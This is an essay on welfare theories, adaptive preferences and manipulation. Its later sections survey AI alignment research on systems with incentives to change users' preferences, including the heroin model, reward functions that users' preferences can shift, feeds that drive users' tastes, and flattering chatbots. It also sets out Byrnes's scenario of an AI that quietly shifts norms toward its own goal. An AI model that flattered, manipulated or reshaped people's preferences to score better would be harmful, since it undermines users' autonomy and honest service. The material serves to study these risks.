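Sugden thinks economists should study what people are able to choose instead of trying to work out what they really prefer. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, quotes his view that "a person is well-off by being able to choose whatever she might desire", provided she is willing to pay for it. On this view, people's options have value for them even if their preferences are inconsistent or change over time. Sugden's ideal person is a responsible agent who identifies with all their past, present and future actions and doesn't attribute earlier choices to a less rational self.

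This standard can't be gamed just by changing what people choose, because it depends only on the options they have. If rats can choose between cocaine and water, adding a saccharin lever is an improvement whichever lever they press. The standard also avoids the problem with adviser theories, which require someone to decide what a person would want under ideal conditions.

But options are hard to compare. Fumagalli points out that Sugden's test ranks two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other. A town with buses, trains and taxis offers more opportunity than a town with only buses and trains. If the second town also has bicycle lanes and the first doesn't, the test can't rank them. A person's options also depend on what other people choose. A student can leave TikTok, but she can't have a campus without TikTok unless everybody else leaves too.

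Fanciullo's more basic objection is that someone could have every possible opportunity throughout life and sleep through all of it. It is hard to believe that this life would go as well as one with the same opportunities and a great deal of satisfaction. He thinks options are valuable because people may want to use them. If so, a system could easily meet Sugden's standard by leaving every option open and persuading people never to take the good ones.

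### Four cases

Four cases show how these views deal with preferences satisfied through wireheading or manipulation. In the *electrode* case, a woman like Portenoy's patient craves the current but gets little pleasure from it and sometimes begs for help to stop. The *staged life* case is Kagan's deceived businessman. In the *installed desire* case, the lonely man has a new preference for the program, which he enjoys and is glad to have. In the *chatbot* case, a man asks for an honest opinion about a quarrel, gets flattery that he takes to be honest, and keeps coming back.

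| What counts | Electrode | Staged life | Installed desire | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, taken at face value | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| All actual preferences | Small gain, large losses elsewhere | No gain | Gain | Gain in comfort, but no honest opinion |
| Idealised preferences | Probably no gain | No gain | Gain if he would still want it with full information | Probably no gain |
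| Endorsed preferences | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain only if he is content to want praise |
| Genuine attraction (Heathwood) | Gain only while the current really appeals | No gain | Gain | Gain from the praise, perhaps losses later |
| Apparent satisfaction of genuine preferences (Fanciullo) | Gain only while the current really appeals | Some gain | Gain | Some gain |
| Preferences as evidence | Her choices are poor evidence | His choices are poor evidence | Doubtful, since friends usually make lives better | His choices are poor evidence |
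| Unambiguous choice (Bernheim and Rangel) | Unclear, since her choices conflict | May pass as a gain if the lie is perfect | Gain | Mistake, if he had evidence of the flattery and would otherwise have left |
| Options (Sugden) | No loss if she can stop | No loss if he can still leave | No loss if friends are still available | No loss if blunt advice is available too |

These verdicts cover only the satisfied preference, not the whole life that results. The electrode could satisfy one of the woman's actual desires and still leave her much worse off overall.

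Under the standard rule for satisfying a desire, the businessman gains nothing from the lie. Fanciullo accepts that the businessman would be better off with real love, but thinks that seeming to have it still makes him at least somewhat better off. On this view, an easily produced fake could benefit people, though not as much as the real thing.

On Heathwood's theory, the chatbot's flattery may make the man better off. He asks for an honest opinion, but he may want one only in the way that people want to go to the dentist, and he may find it more appealing to hear that he was right. If so, the flattery satisfies the only one of these desires that counts. The theory can still give grounds to condemn the chatbot if the flattery damages a friendship he cares about, but only once that damage has happened. So judging what is good for people by their feelings instead of their choices doesn't always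 make flattery look worse.

On nearly every view, the lonely man's new preference counts as a gain, or is at least unobjectionable. He is well informed, he endorses the preference, the program truly appeals to him, and he can still go out and meet people. Heathwood openly accepts this kind of result. He also accepts it for a pleasant and harmless version of Parfit's drug, even if the person who takes it wishes they didn't want it.

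Only the evidential view gives much reason for doubt, and that reason comes from the platitude that friends *typically* make people's lives better, not from the man's preferences. Since that allows exceptions, he could be one. Anyone who still thinks the system has wronged him must appeal either to a good that doesn't depend on what he wants or to how he came to have his preferences.

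## Does it matter how a preference was formed?

The lonely man stopped wanting a friend because a system changed him, but people also lose preferences without anyone trying to change them. If he had given up after years of finding no friends, he might have ended up wanting the same evenings with the program. Many philosophers think something has gone wrong in that case too, although they disagree about what.

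### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), to criticise utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify keeping them from him. Elster called preferences that people adjust to fit their options *adaptive preferences*.

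The fox in the fable may falsely believe that the grapes would taste sour. If so, a theory that counts only idealised preferences can ignore his new preference because it rests on a mistake. But his taste may instead have changed, so that grapes like these no longer appeal to him however sweet they are. In that case he isn't mistaken about anything, much like the lonely man.

Elster objected to only some of the people who learn to want what they can get. He contrasted the fox with people who engage in *character planning*, which means recognising that an option is closed and deliberately changing what one wants. A runner with ruined knees might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reports that Elster thought planners usually raise their opinion of what they can have, while people like the fox lower their opinion of what they can't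 have, and often change their preferences more than they need to.

Those are only tendencies, and Colburn finds three attempts in Elster's work to define the difference between adaptation and planning. Elster wrote that adaptation is a "purely causal process", but planning has causes too. He also wrote that adaptation happens without people being aware of it, but so does getting hungry, and nobody thinks wanting dinner is suspect. Finally, he suggested that in planning, people's preferences are shaped by their preferences about what to prefer, whereas in adaptation they are shaped by mere drives.

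Colburn tests this last suggestion on an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has grown up believing that a wife should obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be a wife who has no such disobedient wishes, and she unconsciously suppresses this one. By Elster's test, she is planning her character. Yet her ideal of obedience could itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

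Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves *covert* influence. An influence is covert if it can explain the person's preference only if it is hidden from them. If the fox believed that he disliked the grapes only because they were out of reach, he couldn't go on sincerely disliking them for being sour. The swimmer, by contrast, can say exactly why she took up swimming and still enjoy it. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy, because people subject to it aren't deciding for themselves what is valuable.

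Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown there is anything wrong with preferences formed covertly. It seems possible to acquire a good preference this way. Suppose a man who can't afford to leave his home town gradually comes to love it, and would be embarrassed to learn that his poverty had anything to do with it. He didn't choose to love the town, but that hardly shows he would be better off not loving it.

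Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two by the preferences people end up with, arguing that planners' preferences are coherent afterwards and the fox's aren't. As Colburn explains it, the fox lowers his opinion of one bunch without reconsidering what makes grapes good. He still likes sweet, ripe grapes, so he would presumably eat an identical bunch from a lower branch. The swimmer has changed her reasons as well as her ranking, because she now cares about a smooth stroke and no longer about her time over ten kilometres.

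Usefully, an observer could check this by offering the fox another bunch of grapes. But the test detects only incomplete adaptation. If the fox stopped liking grapes altogether, its preferences would be coherent, and so would the lonely man's if the system had adjusted the rest of them to match.

### People who make do

Adaptive preferences are a serious practical problem when people have few options. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried that people who have long been poor or oppressed may say they are content. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as reporting more well-being than one's circumstances warrant. If a woman who never went to school says she doesn't miss it, a government that relies on her answer can satisfy her preferences without spending anything.

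The philosopher Serene Khader is more cautious about diagnosing adaptation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that name, sets out her definition. A preference is adaptive in her sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
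3. We believe the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

This definition doesn't require the process to be unconscious or irrational. Khader also avoids saying that bad conditions *cause* the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

She warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. In one case, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and she depends on him for income and physical safety. Her choice shows how she ranks two bad options, not that she is indifferent to her health or unable to stand up for herself. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

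The woman is like the students who wanted TikTok gone but wouldn't quit on their own. In both cases, people's preferences may be exactly what they would be in better circumstances, and only their options are poor. If so, changing the preferences would be pointless. Khader says that when such a choice is rational, outsiders should try to change the conditions, not the preference. Her reviewer asks why we should then call the preference adaptive, since there is nothing wrong with it.

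Bruckner has also defended many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. He thinks the test is whether the person approves of the preference on reflection. If someone who couldn't become a pilot has come to love teaching, and her preference passes this test, that preference gives her as good a reason to teach as any other would. He accepts that reflection must meet some standard, because people can reflect and still approve of something irrational, but he thinks requiring full information is too demanding.

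Dale Dorsey argues that if the typical examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, the reason can't be that they are adaptive. For example, two women might both prefer not to study, one because she lost interest after her village closed its school to girls, and the other because she was never interested, even with a good school next door. If ignorance is bad for the first woman, it is probably bad for the second too, so the harm doesn't seem to come from adaptation. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of these preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, a man who has always wanted "challenging" work might lose his job as an engineer and decide that the real challenge is sitting still.

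Dorsey may well be right about what is good for people, but adaptation would still affect how well preferences serve as evidence of it. If the first woman would have wanted to study had the school stayed open, her lack of interest is a result of the closure and doesn't show that she is better off not studying. The second woman's preference is more informative because she had the option. So even if adaptation does no harm in itself, anyone who uses preferences to find out what benefits people has to know which ones merely adapted to the available options.

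### When someone else does the changing

Manipulators try to change people, usually in a direction they choose, whereas nobody is trying to change the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. We could reasonably call all of these manipulation, but philosophers haven't agreed on what they have in common.

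One proposal is that manipulation *bypasses reason*, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. The Encyclopedia objects that this definition is too strict, because none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's ability to deliberate. When he exaggerates, for example, she may still reason well from what he told her.

Another proposal is that manipulation is *hidden influence*. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) combines this with a third idea, *exploiting a weakness*, and defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting vulnerabilities in how they decide. This fits a hotel website that falsely claims to have one room left. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's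 intention has to be hidden, but the intention behind nagging is usually obvious too.

If we drop secrecy and keep only the exploited weakness, we can include the guilt trip, but it becomes unclear what counts as a weakness. A charity that shows donors a photograph of a hungry child relies on pity, which many people would call a virtue. The trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential one, tries to avoid this difficulty by using the manipulator's own standards. On that account, manipulators try to get people to believe, want or feel something that the manipulators themselves think is inappropriate. A charity that thinks pity is the right response therefore isn't manipulating anyone, but neither is a fanatic who terrifies people because he sincerely believes that everyone should be terrified.

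The table applies the three simpler accounts to four ways of changing what someone wants. In exposure therapy, a patient loses a fear by repeatedly facing what they are afraid of. The advertisement example comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. He imagines a woman who says she buys Pongo Peach cosmetics to look good but really buys them because advertisers have linked them to her unconscious desire for adventure. The last row is Parfit's addictive drug, in a version where the person who injects you explains exactly what it does and ignores your objections.

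| Influence | Bypasses reason? | Exploits a weakness? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher gets a class to love poetry | Partly, since enthusiasm is catching | Not usually | Not usually |
| Exposure therapy for a fear of dogs | Largely | No | No |
| Pongo Peach advertising | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parfit's drug, injected openly | Yes | No, though it creates one | No |

The advertisement is wrong on all three accounts. Crisp tests it by imagining the same appeal made openly. If the company said that people with a sense of adventure should buy its cosmetics, customers would laugh. But real advertising may seldom be this effective. The Encyclopedia mentions Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers.

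The other rows are less helpful. If the test is whether an influence bypasses reason, exposure therapy looks almost as bad as the injection. The injection isn't hidden, so a test of hiddenness would allow it, although it is by far the worst case in the table. The injection is probably force rather than manipulation, but then a ban on manipulation wouldn't protect people from having cravings induced in this way. The obvious difference between the therapy and the injection is that the patient asked for the therapy, and none of the three accounts includes that difference.

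People who design menus, shops and feeds often defend their choices by saying that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to describe an operation's risks in terms of either survival or death. The Encyclopedia responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded train to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, some post has to come first in a feed, but the company still has to justify choosing the one that will keep a tired person awake.

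### Manufactured approval

Asking whether people approve of their preferences works for the teacher who wanted to be a pilot. We could use the same test for preferences that someone else has produced, and the runner who now loves swimming passes it.

The lonely man also approves of his preference, but the system could have produced that approval along with the preference. Asking whether he approves of his approval raises the same problem one level up, as it did with Zinke's machine, and there is no further check on the highest level. This can happen without technology. The upbringing of Friedman's obedient wife could have produced both her wish to obey and her approval of that wish.

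Present approval is a particularly bad test for manipulation, because the more skilled the manipulator, the fewer doubts the victim has afterward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing. He thinks we should judge an influence in advance instead.

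One way to distinguish acceptable preference changes from manipulation is to ask for the person's consent before the change. This separates the patient, who wants to stop fearing dogs, from the victim of Parfit's injection. By this test, what the system did to the lonely man would also be wrong if nobody asked him. However, a child can't consent to an education before having one, and Friedman's wife would happily accept a treatment that removed her last disobedient wish. The test may also be circular. Most medical ethicists think that manipulation invalidates consent, so we need another way to recognise manipulation before we can use consent to define it.

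Disclosure is another safeguard, and it works well against tricks that depend on secrecy. Colburn takes an example from Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, making people in the audience want ice cream. (Subliminal advertising probably doesn't work this well in reality.) If the cinema tells them what it did, they may find other reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer fully explain any preference they sincerely hold.

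Disclosure wouldn't help with Parfit's drug, though, because you would wake up wanting the next injection however well you understood how the drug worked. Disclosure also requires someone who knows what to disclose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that even the designers of AI systems don't fully understand how those systems behave. Asking users whether a system has changed them is also unreliable, because the question itself may encourage them to say yes.

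### Preferences about how preferences change

We could look at the whole process instead of a single moment of approval. Colburn holds that people decide for themselves what is valuable only if they are disposed to endorse what they value when they reflect, and their reflection is free from influences that undermine it. He counts covert influence among these, but leaves open whether avoiding it is enough. The case of the openly injected drug suggests that it isn't, because nobody hid the cause of the victim's craving.

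Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference changes from manipulation partly by what people want the process to be like. They call these wants *preference-change preferences*. Someone might be willing to become a vegetarian after reading about farming, but not after hypnosis, even though the resulting preference would be the same. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people have good reason to prefer processes that aren't manipulative, are carried out with their interests in mind, and help them towards their own goals. They accept learning and character planning but reject induced addiction.

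This standard is more useful than present approval because a change can fail it even if the person now likes the change. It also allows for differences between people. Most theories of idealised preference assume that calm reflection reveals what someone really wants, but Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The same process might therefore respect one person and override another.

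But a system could also change people's preferences about how their preferences change. If it first persuaded people that hypnosis is as good a way to form opinions as reading, it could then hypnotise them without violating anything they currently want. To rule this out, we would have to give priority to the preferences people had before the system influenced them. For someone who has used a feed since early adolescence, those preferences may be impossible to identify, and even if we could identify them, we would be judging an adult by what they wanted when they were twelve.

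### Advice and manipulation

Byrnes doubts that there is any principled line between giving people good advice and manipulating them. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we say he manipulated you because we trace the press back to what Bob wanted. We could trace it further, since wants have causes too. For example, an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food. But we ordinarily stop there because we treat a person's wants as the starting point. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict and influence what people will want, the less sense it will make for the AI to think of some of those wants as originating in the people themselves.

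He adds that we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" largely according to whether we like the result. People skilled at influencing others seldom think of themselves as manipulators, which is why the well-known self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

Byrnes then considers ways to draw the line without relying on these intuitions, and finds a problem with each.

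| Proposed test for manipulation | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| The person's values differ from what they would be if the AI had done nothing | Even telling someone true facts can change what they want |
| The AI moves the person away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | Such reflection may have no definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it |
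| The AI is trying to bring about a particular change in what the person wants | An AI can't explain something difficult without trying to change what the person believes, which affects what they want |
| The change has unusually large effects | Good advice can have large effects too |
| People judge the influence to be bad | An AI could gradually change what people consider bad |

Carroll and colleagues find a problem like the one in the first row when they consider how to measure harm. If we compare people with how they were before they used a system, we will count a news feed that keeps them well informed as harmful and blame the system for changes that would have happened anyway.

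Byrnes's objections are convincing against anyone who hopes for a single formula, but his argument about free will is less secure. Colburn's distinction doesn't assume that people's wants have no causes, and he says explicitly that the presence or absence of causation can hardly be the issue. He asks whether the cause could still explain the preference once the person knew about it, which can be true or false even of someone whose every thought is predictable. So at least one meaningful distinction survives Byrnes's argument, though it can't identify every kind of wrongful influence.

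One of his readers offered a different reason for optimism. The reader argued that a general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the parts working on these kept overwriting one another's goals, the mind would get nothing done, so any capable mind must already have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have separate parts in that sense, because people work on one piece of a plan with the rest in the back of their minds. The reader pointed out that they often lose track of the rest. Neither claimed to know the general rule.

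Some cases are clear even without a sharp line between manipulation and acceptable influence. Exposure therapy is acceptable, and injecting a protesting stranger with an addictive drug is not. We can also say that a system that secretly removed the lonely man's wish for a friend wronged him, however happy he is now, because it took away something he cared about without asking him. But we need to know what happened to him to make that judgement, because his present choices and sincere approval would be the same if he had changed his mind after a year of careful thought.

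A vague line between advice and manipulation is more dangerous when an AI has to apply it to its own behaviour. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people, but also wants a particular outcome. It might gradually shift the norms towards that outcome and regard each step as helpful advice.

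## Can a system serve preferences without an incentive to change them?

Byrnes's imagined AI had a goal of its own. But a system can have a reason to change people's preferences even if its only aim is to satisfy them, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Researchers have proposed several objectives that would remove this reason. Some of them work in simple models, but usually either because they stop the system from doing much or because the researchers assume they know how the person would have turned out without the system.

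### An AI that learns from an addict

In *Heroin model*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an AI that treats a person's preferences as a fixed fact it must discover. The AI can only force heroin on the person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it, and the AI infers their preferences from the response.

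The AI assumes that people are rational, so it takes whatever they pursue to be what they prefer. At first it has only a vague idea that people think heroin is bad, and it sensibly leaves the person alone. Then it learns that this person would desperately seek more heroin if it forced the drug on them, but would moderately avoid it otherwise.

A compound preference fits both facts, although no simple preference for or against heroin does. On this reading, the person strongly prefers heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. If a satisfied strong preference counts for 2 and a satisfied mild one for 1, forcing heroin on the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on them.

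The AI's predictions are all correct, but it wrongly assumes that what people do after the injection still shows what they prefer. Armstrong points out that no observation could correct this assumption, because a sufficiently complicated preference can explain any behaviour. If the AI had assumed instead that heroin overwrites people's preferences, it wouldn't have treated the craving as evidence of what they prefer. So learning more about people, or becoming more intelligent, would only make this AI do the wrong thing more reliably.

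### What is a satisfied craving worth?

One of Armstrong's readers found a gap in the argument. The person in the model never chooses whether the AI injects them, so they would behave the same way whether a satisfied craving counted for 2 or for −998. This is because subtracting 1,000 from the value of every outcome after an injection doesn't change which outcome is best. But the AI would inject them in the first case and not in the second, and the model doesn't determine which value the AI will infer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mentions an extreme version of this problem, which is that any behaviour is compatible with valuing every outcome at zero.

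The reader added that people could reveal the missing comparison if they had some control over which branch they ended up in. Suppose another event always came with the heroin, and the person could cause or prevent it. A rational person who thought life with heroin was better would try to cause the event, and one who thought it was worse would try to prevent it. If the person did neither, the AI should conclude that it has no reason to push them toward heroin or away from it.

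Armstrong replied that an AI always has to put different utility functions on a common scale before comparing them. In his original version, the AI judged the size of a reward by how hard people worked for it afterwards, so a desperate search for heroin counted as evidence that heroin was very rewarding. The reader asked why it wasn't evidence that going without heroin had become very unpleasant, which Armstrong called "a good point".

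The objection shows that the AI's bad behaviour doesn't follow just from assuming that people are rational. But it's not very reassuring about real systems, because their designers have to choose a scale, and the easiest choice is to count every success equally. If a company trains its feed to maximise clicks, a user's click counts the same before and after the feed has changed them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that such systems often treat users' behaviour as revealed preferences, and then learn from behaviour that their own output has influenced.

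In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong considers testing for manipulation by rescaling preferences slightly. An AI that wants to instil whichever preference is easiest to satisfy will then choose a different one, but an honest learner's conclusions shouldn't depend so heavily on an arbitrary choice of units. However, the AI could also make people agree to anything it suggests. It would have a reason to do that on almost any scale, so the test wouldn't detect it.

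### A person whose scores change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied the problem with a more general model. Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replaced the single reward function with several, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the AI's actions change the person's state of mind.

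In their main example, an AI can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts with no interest in them and scores the first exposure at −100 and doing nothing at +10. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI stops exposing him, he returns to his original preferences.

Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, over a *horizon* of H steps. If it always does nothing, the total is 10H. If it exposes him at every step, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2).

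| Horizon | Always do nothing | Expose Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the AI scores best by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become. It has an *influence incentive*, which means that every policy (rule for choosing actions) that scores best on its objective changes the person's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. The change counts even if it is a side effect the AI isn't aiming at.

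The AI can add up the original Bob's scores and the converted Bob's scores only if a point means the same thing to both of them, and as with the heroin addict, nothing in their behaviour establishes that. Changing the scores wouldn't solve this problem. If the original Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first exposure at minus a million, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make sure the AI converts him, the original Bob could respond, and they could go on like this forever.

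### Long horizons and short ones

Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result about AIs that add up the scores people give at the time. It applies when a person has two possible sets of preferences, the AI can permanently switch them from the first to the second, and nothing depends on chance. If the AI could get a higher average score per step from the changed person than the best it could get by leaving the person's preferences alone, it has an influence incentive whenever its horizon is long enough.

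An AI can gain from changing a person's preferences even if the new ones are only slightly easier to satisfy, because the loss from changing them happens once and the gain continues. Suppose a feed gets 5 clicks a day from a user and would get 6 if the user's tastes were different, but changing those tastes would lose it 200 clicks. If the feed counts more than 200 days of clicks after the change, it gets more clicks in total by changing the user's tastes.

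The theorem concerns which policy scores best, and doesn't show that any system can find it. In the persuasion experiments, lasting changes in people were hard to produce, and an AI that can't change someone's tastes can't benefit from doing so. But the incentive will remain when more capable systems are built.

Making an AI short-sighted can remove its incentive to change people's preferences, but it also makes the AI ignore the later harms of its influence. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, and some kinds of influence take too many steps for it ever to learn. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less afterwards. A feed that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while a feed with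 a longer horizon shows ordinary news, at least until the last step, when there is no future engagement to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

So lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of incentive to influence users and create another. There may be no horizon length that is safe for everything a feed could do to its users.

### Whose evaluation should count?

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. She then tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant is supposed to satisfy her preferences, it needs a way to choose between her earlier preference and her later one.

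Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to this question and test them on several examples, including Bob and Derek, a reluctant poet adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he was a poet he would hate it and would score each step of that life at −10.

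| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
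| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not affect how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the person the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
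| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

A company that trains a feed to maximise clicks over a long period is roughly using *real-time reward*. This objective serves Derek well, because the misery he would feel as a poet counts against turning him into one, but it converts Bob.

*Final reward* gives the AI even more freedom, because what people thought beforehand doesn't count. Even an AI with a horizon of one step would convert Bob. The AI keeps Derek writing poetry for as long as it can, then lets him stop at the last step, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back on everything with approval. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers comes close to this objective, and the experiments with user feedback showed that flattery can raise those ratings.

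Under *initial reward*, the AI gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it can trap them in the preferences they started with. Derek wants to be a poet at the start, so the AI makes him one and keeps encouraging him, however much he comes to hate it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot that learned what a patient wanted on the first day might go on encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that the patient came in with.

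Relearning people's preferences every so often doesn't fully solve this. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled assistants that constantly update their estimate of a user's values but also pull the user back towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date. Suppose the world changes steadily, and people adapt to it without influencing each other. The equations then imply that a user with an assistant falls 1 + α/λ times as far behind the world as a user without one, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the user is five times as far behind. This result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has measured α or λ in real users.

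*Natural shifts reward* uses the preferences people would have had without the AI, which allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But without the AI, Derek would have gone on dreaming of being a poet, so the AI makes him one. This objective also doesn't count any improvement in people's preferences that they wouldn't have made by themselves. *Constrained real-time reward* goes further and forbids the AI to affect how preferences develop. That protects both men, but it would also prevent a tutor from getting a child interested in history.

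*Myopic reward* makes Derek a poet because he wants it now and his later regret doesn't count. It also leads to clickbait. *Privileged reward* is fine if the designer picks the right version of the person, but picking one is the original problem. If the designer picks the Derek who wants to be a poet, the AI will change him so that he no longer wants to be one.

### Requiring everyone to agree

*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It has two requirements:

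1. Every version of the person that could come about must consider the AI's policy at least as good as the AI doing nothing.
2. Among the policies that pass this test, there must be no other that some version considers better and none considers worse.

This rule allows an AI to change people as long as no version of them objects. But Bob's two selves disagree about everything the AI could do, so the AI does nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations too. The more ways a person could change, the more possible selves can block an action.

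An influence may be objectionable even if every version of the person agrees to it. In another example, a man always drinks one unit of water a day less than he thinks he should, and the AI can raise his target by making him more anxious about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the AI makes him somewhat more anxious, because every version of him considers this at least as good as being left alone. Carroll and colleagues aren't sure whether that is acceptable.

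Their best argument that no formula will solve the problem is a second example with the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, though she doesn't want it to. If it does, she becomes energetic, is glad of the nudges, and would want them even when she is tired.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the other AI to convert Bob. An objective that depends only on the scores has to treat the two cases the same way. An AI that maximizes real-time reward nudges Diana and converts Bob, and one that follows ParetoUD leaves both alone. Treating them differently requires information that isn't in the scores, such as that exercise is good for people, or which ways of changing someone are legitimate.

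A designer could include more information in the scores. For example, people could rate how an AI changed them as well as the result. Carroll and colleagues think this might help, but doubt that designers could ever capture everything relevant. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people help friends and children whose preferences are changing.

### Penalising changes in preferences

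A designer could accept that no objective is perfect and just discourage AIs from changing people too much. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users of a feed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, so it could predict how preferences would develop under a new feed. They then trained feeds on a sum of three scores for the items that users chose: how much users valued them at the time, would have valued them with their original preferences, and would have valued them after using a feed that picked items at random.

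In the simulation, users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a feed could get more engagement from them. The feed trained for long-term engagement, with no penalty, drove most users towards a single taste. The table shows how the different versions of the users would have scored the items from feeds that the researchers trained and tested with full knowledge of how preferences changed.

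| Who scores the items | Feed trained for immediate engagement | Feed trained for long-term engagement | Long-term feed with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users as the feed changed them | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users with their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed scored highest of the three on the usual measure (first row), but what it showed users had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The penalty almost completely fixed this. It also worked when the researchers trained the feed on their learned model of users instead of the real dynamics, which a company wouldn't know.

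The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the unpenalised long-term feed. The researchers describe this as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. But the penalised feed did almost as well as the one trained for immediate engagement, so how much engagement a company would lose depends on which feed it would otherwise have used.

Both of the method's baselines are questionable. Original preferences are a poor standard for anyone who has good reasons to change. Preferences after a random feed are meant to show how people would develop naturally, but a random feed also influences people, and nobody's natural surroundings are random. In practice, the "original" preferences would also come from records of people who had used earlier feeds. Chatbots have the same problem, since a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous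 replies, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out.

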